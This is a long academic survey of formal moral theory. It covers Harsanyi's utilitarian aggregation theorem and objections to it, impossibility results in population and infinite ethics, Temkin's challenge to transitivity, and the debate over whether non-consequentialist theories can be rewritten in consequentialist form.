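A person's preferences between gambles also don't show how much better one outcome is for her than another. Suppose Dana is indifferent between $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,200 or nothing. If we give nothing a utility of 0 and $1,200 a utility of 1, then $500 has a utility of ½. This could be because the first $500 would do her as much good as the next $700, or because every dollar would do her the same amount of good but she dislikes risk.

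### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that he thought supported utilitarianism. It is the best-known attempt to get the content of a moral ranking from its form. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states it with three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- There are social preferences, which also satisfy them.
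- The social preferences are *Paretian*. If everyone likes A at least as much as B, society ranks A at least as high, and if someone also prefers A, society ranks A higher.

We can therefore choose a utility function for each person so that social utility is the sum of individual utilities. A case with two people shows why.

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 |
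| Z | 2 | 2 |

Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each person an expected utility of 2, the same as Z. Both people are therefore indifferent between the toss and Z, so society must be too. Society also maximises expected utility, so it values the toss halfway between X and Y, and must value Z the same. Someone who ranks X and Y the same, but puts Z above both because it is more equal, has to reject one of the assumptions.

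Similar reasoning with other outcomes and other odds shows that if Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*, social utility must have the form

W = αa + βb + a constant,

where α and β are positive. The theorem doesn't determine these weights. If society is indifferent between X and an outcome that gives Ann 0 and Bob 2, Bob's weight is twice Ann's. We could then double all of Bob's numbers and call the result a plain sum, because the unit of his utility scale is arbitrary. So the word "sum" doesn't mean that the two count equally.

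We need a way to compare Ann's gains with Bob's losses. In a second argument, Harsanyi asked what a rational person would prefer if she had an equal chance of being anybody in society, and concluded that she would give everyone's utility the same weight. John Rawls thought that someone in a suitably described position of ignorance would instead protect whoever ends up worst off.

The Paretian assumption causes trouble when people disagree about the facts. If Ann is 90 per cent sure that a horse will win a race, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it won't, they may bet each other one unit of utility. Each expects to gain 0.8 units, so society must prefer that they bet. But one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 1 whatever happens, so a society that weighs them equally must be indifferent. If the weights were unequal, we could adjust the stakes to produce the same conflict. Broome proves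 more generally that unless individuals agree about the probability of every event, no social preferences can satisfy both assumptions.

Broome thinks the theorem is best understood as being about valuation rather than decision. On the reading he developed in other work, the rankings concern what is better for Ann, what is better for Bob and what is better overall. Ann's confidence in a horse doesn't make a bad bet good for her, so we can use the same probabilities throughout. This reading also avoids assuming that Victor benefits whenever he gets what he wants. But we have to know what is good for people before we can apply the theorem, so the theorem can't supply all of a moral theory's content.

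### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the quantity Harsanyi adds up might not be wellbeing. For example, suppose a prospect is better for a person if the expected *square root* of her wellbeing is higher. Her utility is then the square root of her wellbeing.

| | Ann's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing | Total wellbeing | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
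| Unequal outcome | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal outcome | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian chooses the unequal outcome because it has more wellbeing. If we add up utilities, as the theorem allows, we choose the equal outcome. That choice fits *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Harsanyi's assumptions all hold even when we choose this way, so they can't by themselves establish utilitarianism.

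Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer this objection. They imagine a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing, and suppose that she can extend her ranking to risky prospects in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. In the example above, she can't. She prefers both the unequal outcome and its mirror image, in which Bob has 100 and Ann has 0, to the equal one, but no weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities ranks both above the equal one. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, given some technical conditions, she can extend her ranking only if each person's utility measures wellbeing, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. If she can, anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions must also maximise a weighted sum of wellbeing.

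This is a good answer for a utilitarian who already accepts those assumptions. Another utilitarian could conclude from the table that the Paretian assumption is wrong for risky prospects. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognise that they have answered Sen without independently justifying utilitarianism, and they don't show that the weights are equal.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She calls the objection that he confused utility with wellbeing a "semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" didn't refer to one precise quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no settled fact about whether the difference between two lives was, say, twice the difference between two others. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make "wellbeing" precise,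 not mistaking utility for it, and he then asked whether utilitarianism, understood that way, was true.

On her view, the disagreement between the utilitarian and the prioritarian in the table may be partly verbal, since one can describe as 100 and 36 what the other describes as 10 and 6. This is plausible for something as broad as how well a life goes, but less so if wellbeing consists of something we can measure separately. For example, someone who thinks that two hours of a steady headache are exactly twice as bad as one hour has a scale that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

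Hammond, whose conditions on decision trees yield expected utility, also derives a sum of individual welfares. He defines a person's welfare as whatever we ought to maximise when a decision affects only that person. Whether her happiness, tastes or desires count towards it is then an ethical question, as he thinks it should be. The content therefore comes from our answer to that question, because we can use the theorem to combine people's welfares only after we have decided what those welfares are.

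### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome, but many choices affect who will exist. Hammond extends the sum by assigning zero to people who never exist, so the best outcome has the highest total welfare of the people who do exist. This implies what Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

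Ranking populations by total welfare has even worse implications. A million people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 100 million. A million people in agony, at −100 each, together with 201 million people at 1, have a total of 101 million, so the second population ranks as better. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this kind of result the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*.

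If we instead rank populations by average welfare, adding one person in agony can rank above adding 100 people whose welfare is slightly positive. For example, if 100 people already have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to 50.5.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all of the following conditions, other things being equal:

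- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* It is no worse to make one person slightly worse off if enough others thereby have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- *Non-Elitism.* It is no worse to make one person slightly worse off if this raises enough people who are worse off to the same level as her.
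- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* There is some number of people with terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

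The last condition is slightly stronger than the one Arrhenius stated in 2011, because it requires the number of terrible lives to be the same whoever else exists. Thornley notes in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that the proof needs this stronger version. Total utilitarianism violates the condition, and the average view violates Weak Non-Sadism.

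The proof constructs a circle of four populations. Lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living, and those at level 3 are the best of them.

| Population | Who exists | Why it is at least as good as the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | everyone at level 3 | |
| P₂ | some people with excellent lives, the rest at level 3 | Weak Quality Addition and General Non-Extreme Priority |
| P₃ | more people with excellent lives, and some with terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority, applied many times |
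| P₄ | as many people as in P₁, all at level 1 or 2 | Weak Non-Sadism, then Non-Elitism, applied many times |

Transitivity implies that P₄ is at least as good as P₁, but Egalitarian Dominance implies that it is worse. The conditions compare lives only as better or worse, so we can't avoid this contradiction by denying, as a critic of Harsanyi might, that welfare has a precise numerical scale.

Each condition looks hard to give up, so some philosophers have questioned a further assumption, that finitely many slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Roger Crisp asks us to choose between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster that enjoys mild pleasure for as long as we like. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lives. Perhaps autonomy, love and meaning are *higher goods*, and no amount of mild pleasure makes up for losing any of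 them. A theory can then compare populations by their total of higher goods and use lower goods only to break ties. If slight losses never involve higher goods, this theory satisfies all five conditions. The step from P₂ to P₃ fails, because no series of slight losses turns a life at level 3 into a terrible one.

Thornley shows that the same problem arises under risk. Even if we can't reduce a person's welfare gradually, we can gradually increase her *chance* of a much worse life. He replaces Arrhenius's conditions with ones that allow large enough benefits to others to make up for a slight increase in one person's risk, and proves that these are incompatible too. A defender of higher goods must refuse some of these trades, however small the risk. This puts her in much the same position as the driver who couldn't deliver medicine because she might kill a pedestrian.

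Allowing gaps in the ranking blocks Arrhenius's proof only if we also weaken his conditions, because he never assumes that the ranking is complete. We could, for instance, require only that P₂ be *not worse* than P₁. The proof would then fail, since "not worse than" need not be transitive when a ranking has gaps. But the ranking would also give less guidance in exactly the cases where we seemed to need it.

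### Giving up transitivity

Temkin's doubts about transitivity don't depend on comparing populations of different sizes. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) presents what he calls a *spectrum argument*, a kind of argument that often concerns pain. Most people think that a year of agony is less bad than slightly milder pain that lasts three times as long. If we repeat the change often enough, we end up with a faint itch that lasts for an immense time. By transitivity, the itch is worse than the year of agony, which many people can't believe.

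When two pains are about equally intense, we seem to multiply intensity by duration. When one is agony and the other an itch, we don't let duration make up for the difference. Temkin traces the problem to whether an outcome's value depends only on its own features. On the *Internal Aspects View*, it does, so comparing outcomes is like comparing heights, and transitivity follows. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the factors that matter can change with the outcome we are comparing it to. Each step from agony through longer but slightly milder pains to an itch might then be a change for the worse, even though the itch is better than the agony.

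If Temkin is right, we can accept every comparison between Arrhenius's populations without contradiction. But we would still have to choose, and Arrhenius says that he can restate theorems of this kind in terms of what we ought to choose, without using transitivity. It then follows that in some situations every available act is forbidden. So denying transitivity seems to replace a contradiction about value with a moral dilemma.

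Temkin suggested in 1987 that arguments against transitivity might be "a frontal assault on the intelligibility of consequentialist reasoning". Arrhenius thinks this needs to be shown. A consequentialist who gives up transitivity can no longer describe the right act as the one at the top of a ranking. She could instead adopt a rule for choosing when the comparisons form a circle, such as picking the option that beats the most alternatives, but she would have to defend the rule as well as the comparisons.

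### Infinitely many people

Adding up welfare also fails if there are infinitely many people. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that this is a real possibility, since current evidence about the curvature of space is consistent with an infinite universe. If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it stays infinite if we make one of them happier. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, warns that theories based on totals then seem to imply that it never matters what we do. If infinitely many others each have a welfare of −1, the total isn't well defined.

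An obvious response is to stop adding up welfare and say that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. This Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain conflicts with a natural form of impartiality, *anonymity*, which says that two worlds are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

The conflict appears in a population of infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world, everyone with an even number has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. In another, only people whose numbers are multiples of four have 1, and everyone else has 0. The first world is better for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better. Yet both worlds have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0. We can therefore turn one into the other by rearranging which people have which welfare level, so by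 anonymity the two worlds are equally good.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, consider a weaker form of impartiality. It requires only that if one world is at least as good as another, this stays true when we rearrange the people in *both* worlds in the same way. This condition is compatible with Pareto, but together they imply that the ranking has gaps. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Askell. It uses three worlds:

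- *Odd*, where everyone with an odd number has 1 and the others have 0;
- *Even*, where everyone with an even number has 1 and the others have 0;
- *Odd-minus*, which is the same as Odd except that person 1 has 0.

1. By Pareto, Odd is better than Odd-minus.
2. If we swap person 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, Odd becomes Even and Even becomes Odd. If either were better than the other, it would also have to be worse. So they are equally good, if we can compare them at all.
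3. If they are equally good, Even is better than Odd-minus.
4. Now leave person 1 alone and swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Even becomes Odd-minus and Odd-minus becomes Even, so Odd-minus must also be better than Even. This is a contradiction.

Odd and Even are therefore incomparable. We could compare them by adding up welfare in numerical order, and some economists use rules of this kind for successive generations. One of these rules ranks Odd above Even only because the first happy person comes one place earlier. That ranking is hard to reconcile with impartiality, and the weaker condition excludes it.

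Goodman and Lederman also show how much we can still compare. For each person, subtract her welfare in the second world from her welfare in the first, then add up the differences. If the total is the same in any order of addition, a positive total means the first world is better. This solves Bostrom's problem for acts that affect only finitely many people, because making one person happier by 1 unit gives a total of 1 even in an infinite world. If each world contains only finitely many levels of welfare, no ranking can make more comparisons than this while satisfying Pareto, the weaker form of impartiality and one further condition. That condition requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when we average each with a third, person by person. It excludes some views that value equality.

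An act that changes who exists in later generations might affect infinitely many people, and Hájek's example of the pub suggests that almost any act might do that. Askell argues that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, including pairs with no people in common.

*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) concludes instead that value must be agent-relative if we follow Harsanyi in basing ethics on what is good for individuals. If we want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, and our preferences are rational, we must care about some people more than others. The argument is surprising because consequentialists otherwise adopt agent-relative rankings to accommodate constraints. It does not settle which people each of us should favour.

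### Do deontologists need an answer too?

Victor is a problem only for people who hope to derive an ethics from the form of consequentialism. A deontologist can say that torture wrongs its victim without ranking outcomes. But most deontologists also think we have a duty to do good, at least when no constraint applies. They then have to compare populations of different sizes, and Arrhenius's conditions are as plausible for them as for anyone else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) associates puzzles about infinity primarily with theories that appeal to value, such as consequentialism, but Askell argues that even a very weak concern for outcomes is enough to raise them.

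In Askell's example, an agent can cure 50 sick people (act *a*) or leave them sick (act *b*). The agent's choice also determines which infinitely many other people exist, and the two outcomes are incomparable. A deontologist will say that the agent must cure the 50 anyway, because the agent can easily relieve suffering nearby. Askell then adds two more pairs of acts of exactly the same kind, *c* and *d*, and *e* and *f*, with different people in the corresponding roles. The first act in each pair cures 50 people and the second leaves them sick.

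| Act | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| *a* | worse than *f* for infinitely many people and better for nobody |
| *b* | leaves people sick when *a* would cure them |
| *c* | worse than *b* for infinitely many people and better for nobody |
| *d* | leaves people sick when *c* would cure them |
| *e* | worse than *d* for infinitely many people and better for nobody |
| *f* | leaves people sick when *e* would cure them |

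If all six acts are available, and an act that is wrong when there are few options stays wrong when we add more, then every act is wrong. An absolutist can avoid this conclusion by insisting on the duty to cure even when fulfilling it is worse for infinitely many people and better for nobody. Askell thinks that most people would count this heavily against the theory.

A consequentialist avoids this dilemma if she compares outcomes only by Pareto and permits any act unless an alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. But her verdict is hardly more attractive, because it implies that she may do *b*, *d* or *f*, each of which leaves 50 people sick, and that all three cures are wrong.

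## If two theories give the same verdicts, are they the same theory?

Suppose that Dana and her sister Ruth give the same verdict on every possible act. Both think that Dana must drive Luis to the hospital, Dana because she promised and Ruth because the outcome in which Dana drives him ranks above the one in which she works. The sisters will never give anyone conflicting advice, and according to James Dreier, they don't disagree about anything.

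### Two scales for one temperature

Dreier compares a theory and its consequentialist counterpart to the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument.

1. Every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case.
2. Theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case are *notational variants*, meaning that they express one view in different words.
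3. So every plausible moral view has both a consequentialist and a non-consequentialist formulation.
4. The distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is therefore unimportant, and even empty.

The first premise is doubtful for theories that allow dilemmas or menu-dependence, and a counterpart that matches a theory's verdicts when outcomes are certain may still give different verdicts under risk. Even if the first premise is true, the argument still depends on the second.

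Dreier uses an example about equality to support the view that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory. A follower of John Rawls might say that equality in an outcome helps to make the act that produces it right, but doesn't make the outcome good. A consequentialist might say that equality makes the outcome good and thereby helps to make the act right. On both views, equality counts in favour of the same acts to the same degree. S. Andrew Schroeder agrees that these two people probably disagree only about when to use the word "good".

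Dreier needs a general claim about goodness to extend the point to every theory, and he credits that claim to Philippa Foot. He thinks any idea we have of a good outcome is "too weak and thin" to differ from our idea of what to choose, though he calls this a hunch. If he is right, Ruth adds nothing to "Dana should drive Luis" when she says this option has the best outcome. A. C. Ewing went further in 1939 and held that "good" simply means "what ought to be brought into existence, other things being equal". A deontologist who says it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome would then be misusing a word, which seems too easy a way to refute deontology.

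Frank Jackson's case of the two arms gives us some reason for doubt, since actualists and possibilists rank the outcomes identically but disagree about what ought to be done. The deontologist can also answer Dreier directly by saying what she means by "good".

### Better but wrong

Schroeder borrows a theory from Robert Nozick that requires us to maximise the happiness of all living beings, but never to use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and we can trade one creature's gain against another's loss, while the constraint only divides acts into those that violate it and those that don't. The two parts have different sources, since happiness matters to anything that can feel and the constraint depends on the separateness of persons. These differences give someone who holds the theory a reason to call happiness good and describe the constraint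 as something else, so that goodness is one of two things that make an act worth choosing.

Robin's options show what she would lose by adopting Dreier's notation. Assume that robbery violates the constraint. The numbers are illustrative.

| Robin's option | Happiness produced | Violates the constraint? | Verdict | Place in the counterpart's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the poor all he can spare | 10 | no | required | first |
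| Give them half of that | 6 | no | wrong | second |
| Rob a rich man and give them the money | 15 | yes | wrong | third |

The deontologist thinks that the robbery has the best outcome and is wrong anyway. Schroeder calls such acts "better-but-wrong", and gives another example, a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. In the counterpart theory, the robbery ranks last, below giving too little. The ranking can still put a generous robbery above a mean one, but it no longer shows that the robbery has a better outcome than the act Robin is required to do.

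Dreier can point out that the verdicts haven't changed, but people use judgements about outcomes for more than choosing. If Robin commits the robbery, the deontologist can condemn it and still be glad that the poor are so much better off. Someone who accepts the counterpart, and thinks we should hope for higher-ranked outcomes, has to say that Robin should wish he had given half of his own money instead. Schroeder sees some promise in the idea that goodness has a separate role in assessing attitudes like hope and regret. Dreier could restore the equivalence by replying that his ranking concerns only choice, but this reply isn't open to Portmore, who ranks outcomes by what people have reason to want.

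Dreier's claim about goodness also undermines attempts to improve on theories by rewriting them. If "best" means "most worthy of choice", the principle that we may always bring about the best outcome is true by definition, and every theory includes it. Schroeder concludes that Portmore's argument succeeds only if Dreier's fails, though philosophers often treat the two as allies.

### Right for different reasons

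Portmore replies to Dreier that "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right", a remark Dietrich and List quote. Ruth and Dana agree about which acts are right but give incompatible accounts of why.

Dietrich and List say that a theory's verdicts *underdetermine* the theory, and they compare this with a problem that W. V. Quine raised about science. Two scientific theories can imply all the same observations and still describe the world differently. In Newton's physics, for example, we would observe the same things whether the whole universe was at rest or drifting through space at a constant speed. Instrumentalists, who value a theory for how well it accommodates observations, think little depends on which description we pick. Scientific realists think that at most one is true. By analogy, Dreier is an instrumentalist about ethics, and Dietrich and List think that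 anyone who attaches importance to moral reasons ought to disagree with him.

Dietrich and List's own framework shows that some cases of underdetermination are less serious than others. Ethical egoists think each person should do whatever is best for herself. We could say that only Jane's wellbeing matters when Jane is choosing and only Mary's matters when Mary is choosing. Or we could say that the same thing matters whoever is choosing, the chooser's own wellbeing. On their definitions, the first version is consequentialist and the second isn't, because whether an option is good for the chooser depends on who the chooser is. It is hard to imagine two egoists arguing over which version is right. Dreier's comparison with thermometers seems about right here, so a difference in formal structure isn't enough to show that two theories really conflict.

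There is an argument that Ruth and Dana's disagreement is no more substantial, even though it appears to be. For Ruth's theory to match Dana's, an act must have the top-ranked outcome in exactly those possible cases where Dana thinks it right. Likewise, a consequentialist theory that matches a Kantian's must rank an act's outcome first in exactly those cases where the act respects humanity. Such a perfect match seems to need an explanation, and the simplest is that "respects humanity" and "has the top-ranked outcome" describe the same property.

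Marius Baumann replies in *Going Algorithmic* that explanations have a direction, which a perfect match in verdicts lacks. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different properties, even though any triangle with one must have the other. Similarly, a Kantian thinks that respect for humanity makes an act right, while her consequentialist counterpart thinks that the rank of the outcome does. Dreier could apply the recipe again, this time to the explanation, and say that having shown somebody disrespect is a bad feature of the outcome. Baumann doubts that this captures what the Kantian meant. Kamm's claim that persons are inviolable, for instance, isn't about which outcomes are better. Baumann admits that this doesn't refute Dreier, who can still insist that only the verdicts matter. But Dreier then needs people to accept that premise, and most find it implausible.

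If Baumann is right, we can also reject Jennie Louise's claim that "we are now all under the consequentialist umbrella" and Brown's conclusion that consequentialism would be empty if every theory fitted under it. Baumann thinks both conclusions depend on treating a theory as a way of sorting acts into right and wrong. But a family of theories that could give any set of verdicts might still exclude most explanations of those verdicts.

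He takes the same view of Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism (which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject) largely agree about what to do. Parfit compared the three traditions to climbers on different sides of one mountain. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, describes this argument as a defence of moral realism against the worry that people disagree too deeply about ethics for any moral truth to exist. But if the theories still conflict about what makes acts right, some deep disagreement remains.

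The analogy with science is limited because physicists can usually agree on what they observed before they agree on a theory. Moral verdicts are less stable, since a person who comes to accept Dana's explanation may change her mind about a hard case. In practice, when two theories give exactly the same verdicts, it is nearly always because somebody built them to match.

### Anyone can rewrite a rival

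People who aren't consequentialists can also copy other people's verdicts. Suppose taking the work would produce more wellbeing than driving Luis, so a utilitarian thinks Dana should work. People from other traditions could adopt this verdict, and every other verdict the utilitarian gives, while keeping their own explanations.

- A Kantian could say that acts are right because they respect humanity, and that we respect humanity exactly when we give everybody's interests equal weight in maximising total wellbeing.
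- A believer could say that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to maximise total wellbeing.
- A contractualist could say that acts are right because they accord with principles nobody could reasonably reject, and that the only such principle is to maximise total wellbeing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general method. If acts are right on one theory because they have feature F, and on another because they have feature G, a defender of the first can adopt the second theory's verdicts by adding that an act has F if and only if it has G. The encyclopedia traces this point to Paul Hurley and Benjamin Sachs. Portmore uses it to argue that if having a consequentialist counterpart made Dana a consequentialist, she would by the same reasoning be a Kantian and a contractualist as well, although these theories conflict. This is a good reply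 to Louise, but it doesn't affect Dreier's position, because he accepts that all of these are the same view.

The recipe works only if F and G could coincide. Baumann imagines a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and which specifies who those people are. It can't match utilitarianism, because utilitarianism will sometimes require the chosen to suffer for everyone else's sake. "Respects humanity" is more adaptable because it can be interpreted in so many ways.

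Deontologists can also copy a consequentialist's verdicts without using his ranking of outcomes. Hurley suggests ranking acts directly, as better or worse in themselves. Sachs's simpler method is to list one commandment for each verdict, such as "Don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan compared lists of this kind to shopping lists, and it is fair to doubt that they are moral theories. Baumann considers how to shorten them. If a consequentialist theory never requires torture for its own sake, the deontologist can replace many entries with a single rule against such torture. But most consequentialists think it is sometimes right to lie, so a general rule against lying would need exceptions.

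Baumann finds two traditional tools that a deontologist could use to match utilitarian verdicts. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a death that we foresee but intend neither as an end nor as a means. A deontologist can therefore forbid killing in general and still allow a rescue that has somebody's death as a side effect. But the doctrine doesn't permit everything utilitarianism requires. Suppose, for example, that the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which would use him as a means. For such cases the deontologist could use W. D. Ross's *prima facie duties*, which apply unless a weightier duty overrides them. She can say that the duty not to kill always counts but that the duty to save five people outweighs it here. If she adjusts the weights to fit each new utilitarian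 verdict, however, her theory is only a more orderly list of those verdicts.

*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann's next chapter, compares both kinds of rewriting with attempts by some philosophers of science to find procedures that would turn any theory into a rival with the same observable implications. A crude example of such a rival is the theory that everything happens as physics predicts while somebody is watching, and differently when nobody is. No observation could refute this theory, but nobody has a reason to believe it. Showing that a rival exists therefore establishes little unless the rival is also plausible.

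### Does consequentialism absorb more than its rivals?

Martin Peterson has claimed that consequentialism can absorb its rivals but they can't absorb it. If he is right, this asymmetry would give consequentialism a special place in ethics even if every tradition offered its own explanations.

The Kantian, theological and contractualist versions of utilitarianism count against this claim. The claim may look more convincing than it is if we compare consequentialism, with its ranking left open, to a rival whose principle is already specified. Utilitarianism, which specifies its ranking, can't absorb other theories any more than the theory about God's chosen people can. If we leave both sides equally open, a list of commandments can express more than a ranking can. Of the 4,096 rightness functions for one agent and three worlds, only 13 fit a complete ranking, but a list can express them all,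 since "don't do any of these" is a clear instruction even if nobody can obey it. Consequentialists can absorb more of these functions only if they loosen the definition of a ranking or count the menu of options as part of the outcome.

Consequentialism does better in another respect, because a fixed ranking connects a theory's verdicts on different sets of options, while a list need not. Baumann thinks we expect a moral theory to reveal such connections. But the restrictions that give a ranking this advantage also prevent it from fitting every theory.

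Peterson also thinks that rewriting is useful. He says traditional non-consequentialists can't draw three distinctions until they have rewritten their theories: between assessing acts and assessing rules, between actual and expected consequences, and between single choices and sequences of choices. He adds that shared concepts would help people with different ethical views understand one another. Schroeder doubts that deontologists need to rewrite anything to get these benefits, and he thinks the shared language can mislead. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask how a deontologist would rank an act with an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or being morally neutral. This question may not arise for a Kantian who judges acts by their *maxims*, the principles on which people act, because the chances don't affect whether a maxim is acceptable.

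Schroeder's best example comes from health economics. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares policies by how much good they do for the money. In its simplest form it ignores who gets the benefits, though economists know how to include distribution. In a 1996 discussion of the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of a population's health, Christopher Murray cited a good deal of evidence that most people care about distribution. He decided not to include it because the evidence about how they care was conflicting. The simplest version therefore remained the default, and officials who use such figures may not realise that the figures ignore distribution. Even if two notations can express the same moral views, the choice between them can affect which views people act on.

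### Bad because wrong?

Ruth thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because outcomes that contain broken promises rank low. E. F. Carritt argued in 1928, and Ross in 1939, that this explanation is backwards. They thought that if broken promises are bad at all, we should believe this only because breaking one is wrong. Consequentialists like Portmore argue that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes, and so Carritt and Ross are the ones who reverse the explanation.

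It would help to find a case that is bad but not wrong, or wrong but not bad, because both sides expect the cases that are both. This is easy with pain, since a toothache is bad even if nobody has done anything wrong, but much harder with promises. Suppose Dana promised to drive Luis to an appointment, but her car breaks down through no fault of her own. It is bad if he misses the appointment, but a utilitarian already counts that. If a neighbour gives him a lift and he doesn't mind at all, it is difficult to find anything bad, although Dana didn't do what she promised. The *extra* badness that the consequentialist needs seems to appear only when somebody has acted wrongly.

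Ruth could answer that only a deliberate breach is bad, and she can define "deliberate" without mentioning wrongness, so her answer isn't circular. But she still has to explain why outcomes with deliberate breaches rank lower, and most people would answer "because it is wrong to break your word on purpose". The example therefore gives some support to Carritt and Ross about promises, but it doesn't affect the consequentialist's account of pain. Many deontologists already hold this mixed view.

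Sachs poses a dilemma for the consequentialist who says that the best outcome determines what is permissible. She can mean the morally best outcome or the best in some non-moral sense. If she means morally best, then permissible acts presumably make an outcome morally better, so she must already know which acts are permissible. If she means non-morally best, Sachs doubts that this claim has drawn many philosophers to her theory. The second objection seems too quick, because utilitarians do believe that facts about happiness and suffering, which we can recognise without any moral theory, determine what we may do. The dilemma is more serious for people who rank outcomes by broken promises and violated rights.

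### Clean hands

Suppose the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. A deontologist thinks you must refuse. The usual consequentialist counterpart of deontology reaches the same verdict by ranking the outcome in which you kill lower, relative to you, than the one in which the mafia kills five. Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that this gives the wrong reason for refusing. In his view, you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing, who isn't a mere means. He argued that on the counterpart theory, you refuse out of a self-indulgent preference for not being the one who kills.

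Portmore, who defends his own side in the encyclopedia entry he wrote on consequentializing, replies that Howard's inference is invalid. Howard reasons that your reasons not to kill come from the victim's value, so they don't come from your reasons for preferring one outcome to another. But they could come from both, just as water can come from a reservoir through a pipe. On Portmore's Kantian view, the respect you owe the sixth person is why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't treat him as a mere means, and killing him is wrong because you ought to prefer that outcome.

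Portmore is right about the logic, and the explanation now starts with the victim, but the step from respect to preference is difficult. The five strangers are ends in themselves too, and the mafia will treat them as mere means if you refuse. If respect is a matter of what we should prefer to happen, it isn't obvious why it should favour one person over five. A Kantian can say that respect governs how you yourself treat people, not what you should want to happen. But then respect already explains why you mustn't kill the victim, and the preference adds nothing.

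Portmore says he hasn't become a Kantian, because he classifies theories by the feature that ultimately makes acts right, not by the deepest rationale for it. He compares his case to that of Paley's believer, who thinks that God's will makes acts right and that the goodness of outcomes explains what God wills. If this believer became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, he would have to conclude that doing so was right, and a utilitarian wouldn't. So the believer isn't a consequentialist, even though his explanation starts with outcomes. Similarly, Portmore can start with respect and still be a consequentialist, provided that the ranking of outcomes makes acts right.

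This reply is consistent and, contrary to Dreier, it gives the distinction between the two camps some content, though less than we might have expected. A consequentialist and a Kantian could agree about every verdict and about why persons matter, and disagree only about whether respect for persons determines what is right directly or through a ranking of outcomes.

### Losing the reason for rewriting

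Sergio Tenenbaum coined the phrase "earnest consequentializing" for attempts like Portmore's to rewrite a theory in order to believe the result. Baumann cites Tenenbaum among the philosophers who hold that theories with the same verdicts can still differ about what makes acts right. An earnest consequentializer needs this to be true, because otherwise her new theory would be the same as the old one. But it also means that a theory can't just match the verdicts of common morality, because its explanation of them could still be wrong. Schroeder reports doubts about whether Portmore's explanation is attractive, and mentions Tenenbaum and Hurley in this connection.

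Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that rewriting other theories in consequentialist form undermines the reason for doing so. He thinks people find it compelling that we may always bring about the best outcome because they see acting as only *producing* outcomes. If that is all an act is, only an outcome could make it wrong. But beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, so if a despot offered you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, it wouldn't follow that you should, even if believing it would make things go best. Some acts may be like beliefs in this way. Keeping a promise, for example, seems to be a response to something that has already happened.

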